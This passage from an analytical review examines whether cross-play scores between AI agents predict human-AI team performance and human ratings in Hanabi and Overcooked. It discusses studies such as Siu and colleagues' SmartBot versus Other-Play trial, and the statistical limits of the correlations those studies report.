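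*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two Hanabi agents trained with human data, and experts who had each played for more than 500 hours, as partners for human players. All the players had random usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal them. Averaged over all partners, both agents outscored the experts. The agents tended to do better with non-experts, but experts did clearly better than the agents when their partner was another expert. Each group played few games, so this pattern is uncertain. If it holds, whether an agent or an expert is the better partner depends on who is playing, and an average score with people depends on the mix of players tested.

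Proxies have similar problems in Overcooked. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how learned human models and people played in three kitchens, and found the models covered only part of what people did. It concludes that scores with such models cannot compare methods comprehensively. These scores may also understate how well an agent plays with people, since the self-play agents in Carroll and colleagues' tests did less badly with real users than with a model of human play.

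### Overcooked with real people

Trials with people are easier to run in Overcooked, where rounds are short and newcomers learn the rules quickly. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) used the game to introduce fictitious co-play. The method trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies of each at several stages of training. It then trains a new agent to play well with all of them, so that the agent practices with weak partners as well as strong ones. People in the trial strongly preferred these agents to agents from ordinary self-play and to agents trained with a model that imitates human players.

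That success did not carry over to Hanabi. For the 2025 challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues trained 36 self-play agents, saved four copies of each and used all 144 as training partners. The resulting agent scored 14.01 with the proxies, 7 points below off-belief learning. This result comes from a single agent trained with one seed, so another run might do better, but a method's results with people in one game do not reliably predict its results in another.

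A later study measured the same methods with both agents and people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether practice in many kitchens could replace practice with many partners. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), is ordinary self-play in which a program generates a new kitchen for each game. They compared it with three methods that train in a single kitchen:

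- IPPO, which is plain self-play;
- fictitious co-play;
- E3T, a form of self-play that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict the partner's moves.

They also tested a fine-tuned version of CEC, with some extra training in the kitchen used for the test. Every method had six runs.

CEC had a higher average cross-play score across the five standard kitchens than any of the three single-kitchen methods, even though it had never trained in those kitchens. Fine-tuning raised its score further.

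Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people online, 40 for each of the two hardest kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Each person played several rounds of 200 time steps. The methods appeared in random order, and each round used an agent from a different run. This improves on Hu and colleagues' trial, which used only one agent per method.

Both versions of CEC scored higher with people than IPPO and fictitious co-play did, as cross-play would predict. But E3T scored highest with people, although both versions of CEC had beaten it in cross-play. Jha and colleagues describe CEC as approaching E3T's score, so the reversal may be small. It may also partly reflect the choice of kitchens, since the cross-play average covers five and the human trial only two.

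Pairing agents trained by different algorithms did not correct the prediction. Jha and colleagues worried that all six runs of a method might share one strategy, such as always walking clockwise, and so score well together without being able to play with anyone else. They therefore also paired agents across methods and calculated which method a population of players would move towards if each player kept switching to whichever method scored better. The population moved towards CEC or its fine-tuned version, not E3T.

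The trial also gives some support to the claim that good cross-play is necessary for good scores with people. In a kitchen they had not trained in, IPPO and fictitious co-play agents failed with human partners, as they had in simulation. But these agents had not learned to work in the new kitchen at all, so their failure confirms only that incompetent agents do badly with everyone. It leaves open whether competent agents with clashing conventions must also do badly with people.

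### Why people can reverse the order

An example shows how each of the three claims can fail. Suppose two cooks share a ring-shaped corridor. They score 10 if they walk round it in the same direction and 0 if they keep blocking each other. Half the runs of method A learn to walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, while every run of method B learns to walk clockwise.

| Partner | Method A | Method B |
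|---|---|---|
| Agents from other runs, in a large pool | 5 | 10 |
| People who follow their partner's direction, losing a point while they work it out | 9 | 9 |
| People who always walk anticlockwise | 5 | 0 |

Method A does well with people who follow their partner despite its low cross-play, so high cross-play is not logically necessary for scoring well with humans. If people insist on walking anticlockwise, the cross-play ranking reverses, because method B scores zero despite its perfect cross-play. Scores with human partners depend on people's habits and how readily they change them, which cross-play between agents does not measure.

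In Hanabi, those habits include conventions learned outside the game, and telling a model about them can raise its score. In the challenge, DeepSeek-R1's two-player score with the proxies rose from 5.43 to 9.91 when its instructions included the H-Group conventions, with no other change to the model. With three players, the same instructions added only 0.24 points. Both estimates are imprecise because each setting had 100 games.

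People also vary more than runs of one method do. In a user study in Overcooked by Sarkar and colleagues, the convention that ordinary self-play found suited only half of the situations where different conventions call for different moves. An agent that could follow several conventions outscored an expert human partner on average, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

People and agents can also adapt to each other during a game, which can raise or lower the score. A person who notices that the other cook never fetches plates can start fetching them, so an agent that would have stalled with another agent can still score. But an agent that adapts to the person may lose points. Jha and colleagues suggest this as one reason CEC scored below E3T. CEC agents collided with people less often and moved out of their way more, which lowers the score when the person is following a poor plan. E3T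 agents had trained in the test kitchen and may have focused more narrowly on scoring.

Finally, people make mistakes that trained agents never make. They forget a hint, misread a card or put a plate in a useless place, and the agent then has to play from a position that no training partner would have created. Cui and colleagues found that unfamiliar play can cause severe failures even between agents. When they trained k-level agents one level at a time, the level-5 agent lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the level-4 agent it had trained with, and in 19.8% of games with level-4 agents from other runs. In more than 90% of the lost games they examined, the agent had expected to gain by playing the card that ended the game. Training all the levels at once, so that every agent practised with partners that were still changing, reduced the share of games lost this way with unfamiliar agents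 to 0.6%.

Before recruiting human partners, a tester can check how well agents cope with a partner's mistakes by rerunning every pairing in the cross-play matrix with a small share of one partner's moves replaced by random legal ones. Two methods with equal cross-play scores may score differently on this test. Random moves are a crude imitation of human error, since people tend to make plausible mistakes, so an agent that copes with random moves may still fail with a forgetful person.

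## Whether cross-play predicts how people rate an AI partner

A person can score well with an agent without enjoying the game, trusting the agent or wanting to play with it again. They may have had to make up for the agent's poor play, or spent the whole game guessing what it meant. Cross-play could therefore predict scores without predicting ratings, or the reverse. Ratings matter because people outside an experiment can often refuse to use an agent they dislike.

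In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), people played with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than objective performance did. When people said which of two agents they preferred, perceived warmth had the largest effect. A one-standard-deviation difference in warmth tripled the odds of preferring an agent, in a model that also included perceived competence and the score. The game was a social dilemma, in which the players' interests partly conflict, so warmth may matter more there than in Hanabi. But in *More than Task Performance* (2024), Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues argue that task performance alone is not enough to judge a Hanabi partner either.

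### A rule-based bot against Other-Play

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) were the first to compare a learning agent with a rule-based one on both scores and people's opinions. The learning agent came from SAD + AUX + OP (Other-Play), which then had the highest published cross-play score. The rule-based agent was SmartBot, which had the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent. Bard and colleagues note that SmartBot assumes its partners follow its own rules, so it isn't designed for unfamiliar partners as Other-Play is. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

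Each of 29 adults played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order of the agents and did not tell participants which was which. After every game, participants rated 12 statements on a 7-point scale, such as "I understand the agent's intentions". At the end, they compared the two agents on eight questions.

The agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). This gives no sign of the advantage that the researchers expected, but with 87 games per agent and scores that varied widely between games, it doesn't show that the two were equally good. Participants still clearly preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better Hanabi player. They had no clear preference on the eighth, which was about mental workload.

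Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored far more with the Other-Play agent. Three participants reached 24 points in at least one game with the Other-Play agent, and all three gave the most extreme answer in favour of SmartBot. The participant with the highest total over all six games also preferred SmartBot. The totals below are for three games, so the maximum is 75.

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot |
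|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 out of 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 out of 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 out of 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 out of 7 |

These four cases are unusual, but the link between score and ratings is also weak in the full sample. The score correlated at about 0.28 with ratings of how well the team was playing, and had no significant correlation with ratings of how well the agent itself was playing.

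Siu and colleagues divided the participants into 19 self-described experts and 10 self-described novices. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally, but experts rated Other-Play much lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The researchers suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge less useful. In support, they note that experience correlated significantly with the score in SmartBot games (0.25) but not in Other-Play games (0.19). Those correlations are too close to support a difference between the agents, so the experts' ratings are better evidence.

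People preferred SmartBot, but SAD + AUX + OP later had much better cross-play results with agents from other algorithms. Siu and colleagues argue that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners who were also trained to play with strangers, while human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss mistakes afterwards. SmartBot's rules resemble conventions that many of these players already knew. But a comparison of two agents can't separate the effect of cross-play from the effects of their other differences.

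### Eight agents and 241 people

Four of the same researchers later ran a much larger trial. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* first measured a range of agents without human players, as described earlier, and then tested eight of them with 241 participants. The eight included rule-based bots, learning agents and a bot that moved at random. Each participant played two blocks of four games.

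The outcome was a teamwork rating that combined a participant's answers to six 7-point questions about playing with the agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* gives the range of this rating as 0 to 35, although six answers scored from 0 to 6 would total at most 36. The discrepancy would not affect the correlations as long as the researchers calculated every rating the same way.

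They then correlated the ratings with each measure of the agents separately. Without the random bot, the main results were:

| Measure | Correlation with the teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Intra-algorithm cross-play | 0.23 |
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.20 |
| Self-play | 0.17 |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play | 0.05 (not significant) |

Leaving out the random bot is sensible. It can't play, so it scores badly with every partner, and people would probably dislike it. Including it would therefore make almost any measure of competence look like a good predictor of people's ratings. SAD had a similar effect in the comparison with Clone Bot.

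Action diversity, a measure of how varied an agent's moves are, predicted the ratings about as well as intra-algorithm cross-play. Its correlation with the ratings is 0.233 in the study's main table and 0.322 in an appendix, both higher than the 0.20 for the team's score. The 2025 study concludes that action diversity and the ability to play with other AI agents both predict a person's opinion of an agent better than the score the person achieves with it.

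The second half of that conclusion holds only for cross-play with agents from the same algorithm, which had a higher correlation than the team's score. Cross-play with agents from other algorithms, which seems closer to meeting a stranger, had the lowest correlation in the table.

### Why all the correlations are low

A correlation of 0.23 may still be useful, even though it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ratings, because no measure of the agents could have accounted for most of that variation. Two people who play with the same agent give different ratings because one is more generous, more experienced or luckier with the cards. The agent's cross-play score is the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

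Write $\bar{y}_a$ for the average rating that agent $a$ would receive from a very large number of people, and let $v$ be the share of all variation in ratings that comes from differences between these averages. For a measure $x$ that has one value per agent,

$$r_{\text{individual}} = r(x, \bar{y}) \times \sqrt{v}$$

Here $r(x, \bar{y})$ is the correlation between the measure and the agents' average ratings, which is what a designer choosing between agents would want to know. The table shows how much lower the correlation with individual ratings would be:

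| Share of variation due to the agent | Perfect prediction of average ratings | Correlation of 0.8 with average ratings | Correlation of 0.5 with average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

If the agent accounted for 10% of the variation in individual ratings, a correlation of 0.23 between intra-algorithm cross-play and those ratings would imply a correlation of 0.73 with the agents' average ratings. Intra-algorithm cross-play could then predict well which agent people like better on average, even though it predicts any one person's rating poorly.

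The same formula makes the comparison with the team's score less convincing. People who play with the same agent get different scores, so the team's score can also reflect differences between players, but it is noisy. Hu and colleagues' trial implies a standard deviation of about 5.4 points for single-game scores, which gives an average over four games a standard error of 2.7 points. Cross-play scores average many more games, so the luck of the deck barely affects them. The two correlations therefore differ partly because cross-play is measured more precisely, and the difference is weak evidence about whether people care about winning.

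A fairer comparison would correlate each agent's average rating with its average score when playing with people and with its cross-play score. The 2025 study compares AI-only scores with human-AI scores in a chart. Adding a table of each agent's average score and rating would let readers calculate these correlations and see whether people liked the agents they scored well with.

### Many ratings but few agents

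The trial had many participants but only eight agents. If every participant rated one agent per block and the agents appeared equally often, there were 482 ratings, or about 60 per agent. Excluding the random bot leaves about 420. The published p-value for inter-algorithm cross-play, 0.344, is roughly what a test would give if it treated those 420 ratings as separate data points.

Even if all those ratings were independent, the 95% interval for the team's score would run from about 0.11 to 0.29. The 0.23 for intra-algorithm cross-play is well inside that range, so the data do not show that cross-play is a better predictor than the team's score.

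The intra-algorithm correlation of 0.23 also covers a different set of agents from the inter-algorithm correlation of 0.05. The study leaves rule-based bots out of the intra-algorithm calculation because they have no training runs to pair with each other. With the random bot also excluded, at most five agents remain. The inter-algorithm calculation includes the rule-based bots, so part of the difference between the two correlations may come from the change of agents. Recalculating the inter-algorithm correlation for the learning agents alone would show how much.

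Having more people rate the agents would not make up for having too few agents. With five agents, the correlation between cross-play scores and average ratings must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided), and with seven it must exceed 0.75. These thresholds assume that the agents are independent, which is doubtful when several were trained with the same method.

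The OBL agents in particular could account for most of the result, since they scored very well with other OBL agents and were among those that participants rated highest. An invented example shows what two such agents can do to a correlation:

| Agent | Intra-algorithm cross-play | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First method, early version | 24 | 22 |
| First method, late version | 24 | 22 |
| Second method | 22 | 16 |
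| Third method | 21 | 18 |
| Fourth method | 20 | 16 |

The correlation across all five agents is 0.88, just high enough to count as significant, but among the last three it is zero. In this case, people like the first method, but the data don't show whether the reason is its high cross-play score or something else about it.

OBL's fairly literal reading of hints and its balanced use of colour and rank could also please human partners. An agent that relies almost entirely on rank hints has less varied moves, so action diversity may partly measure that reliance. The study's measures correlate with each other, but the study relates each one to the ratings separately instead of combining them in a multiple regression. It had too few agents for a regression to separate the measures' effects reliably.

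Rewarding an agent for varied moves during training would be a mistake if that variety only accompanies a balanced use of hints. A bot that moves at random also has varied moves, but people wouldn't want it as a partner.

### What the ratings say about inter-algorithm cross-play

The ratings of individual agents, as well as the correlation, are evidence against using inter-algorithm cross-play to predict how people rate an AI partner. Participants gave low ratings to the two agents with the highest inter-algorithm scores and high ratings to OBL, which scored lower on that measure. Similarly, SmartBot was popular in 2021 despite its poor record with other algorithms.

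A correlation of 0.05 doesn't prove that cross-play scores and human ratings are unrelated in general. If the agent accounted for 10% of the variation in individual ratings, a correlation of 0.05 with those ratings would correspond to about 0.16 with each agent's average rating. With only seven agents, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. The correlation also depends on which partner agents are used to compute the cross-play scores.

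A larger test would therefore need more methods, and preferably several runs of each. If the same 482 ratings were split among 24 agents, each would get about 20, so its average rating would be less precise. But a designer would learn much more about whether cross-play predicts ratings for a method not yet tried with people.

### Moves that look bad to a person

Cross-play may miss part of what people dislike because it records only the final score. In the 2021 trial, participants complained about how Other-Play responded to their hints. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some then stopped trying to work with the agent, which made the game less demanding. This may be why participants did not rate SmartBot better than Other-Play on the workload question, and it suggests that low workload may not be a sign of a good partner.

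When an agent ignores a hint, the team may lose only one information token and a turn. If the team recovers, the mistake hardly lowers the average score, but the person has learned that the agent may ignore hints. People can therefore form very different impressions of two agents with equal cross-play scores if one makes small errors they don't notice and the other occasionally does something absurd.

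In the 2025 trial, participants could click to mark an agent's move as questionable while they played. Each mark applies to one move, whereas a rating at the end of a block covers four games. A researcher can check whether the marked moves follow one kind of hint or situation.

A person may mark a move that isn't a mistake. An agent may discard a valuable card for good reasons, given what it knows, and still seem foolish to a partner who can see the card. It may also follow a convention that the person doesn't know. The clicks measure how the agent's play looks to that person, and ratings probably depend on the same thing.

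Siu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that designers could filter out obvious mistakes or give moves that damage trust a heavier penalty during training. A tester can look for such moves before involving people by having a program check each game in the cross-play matrix. The program could count how often an agent plays a card that its information shows is unplayable, or discards one that its information shows is playable. These counts need no extra games. They would miss moves that only look bad, so the tester would have to compare them with people's clicks before using them to predict ratings.

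### Better ratings

The design of a trial affects how much of the variation in ratings comes from the agents. In the direct comparison at the end of the 2021 trial, each person judges both agents by the same standard, so differences in how generously people rate don't affect the result. When people rate one agent at a time, researchers can do something similar by comparing each person's ratings of different agents.

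*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses data from a Hanabi trial in which each of 94 participants played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. Unlike the trials of 2021 and 2025, this one included a human partner for comparison. An agent's rating is easier to interpret beside the same participant's rating of a human stranger, since even a person may be a frustrating partner in Hanabi.
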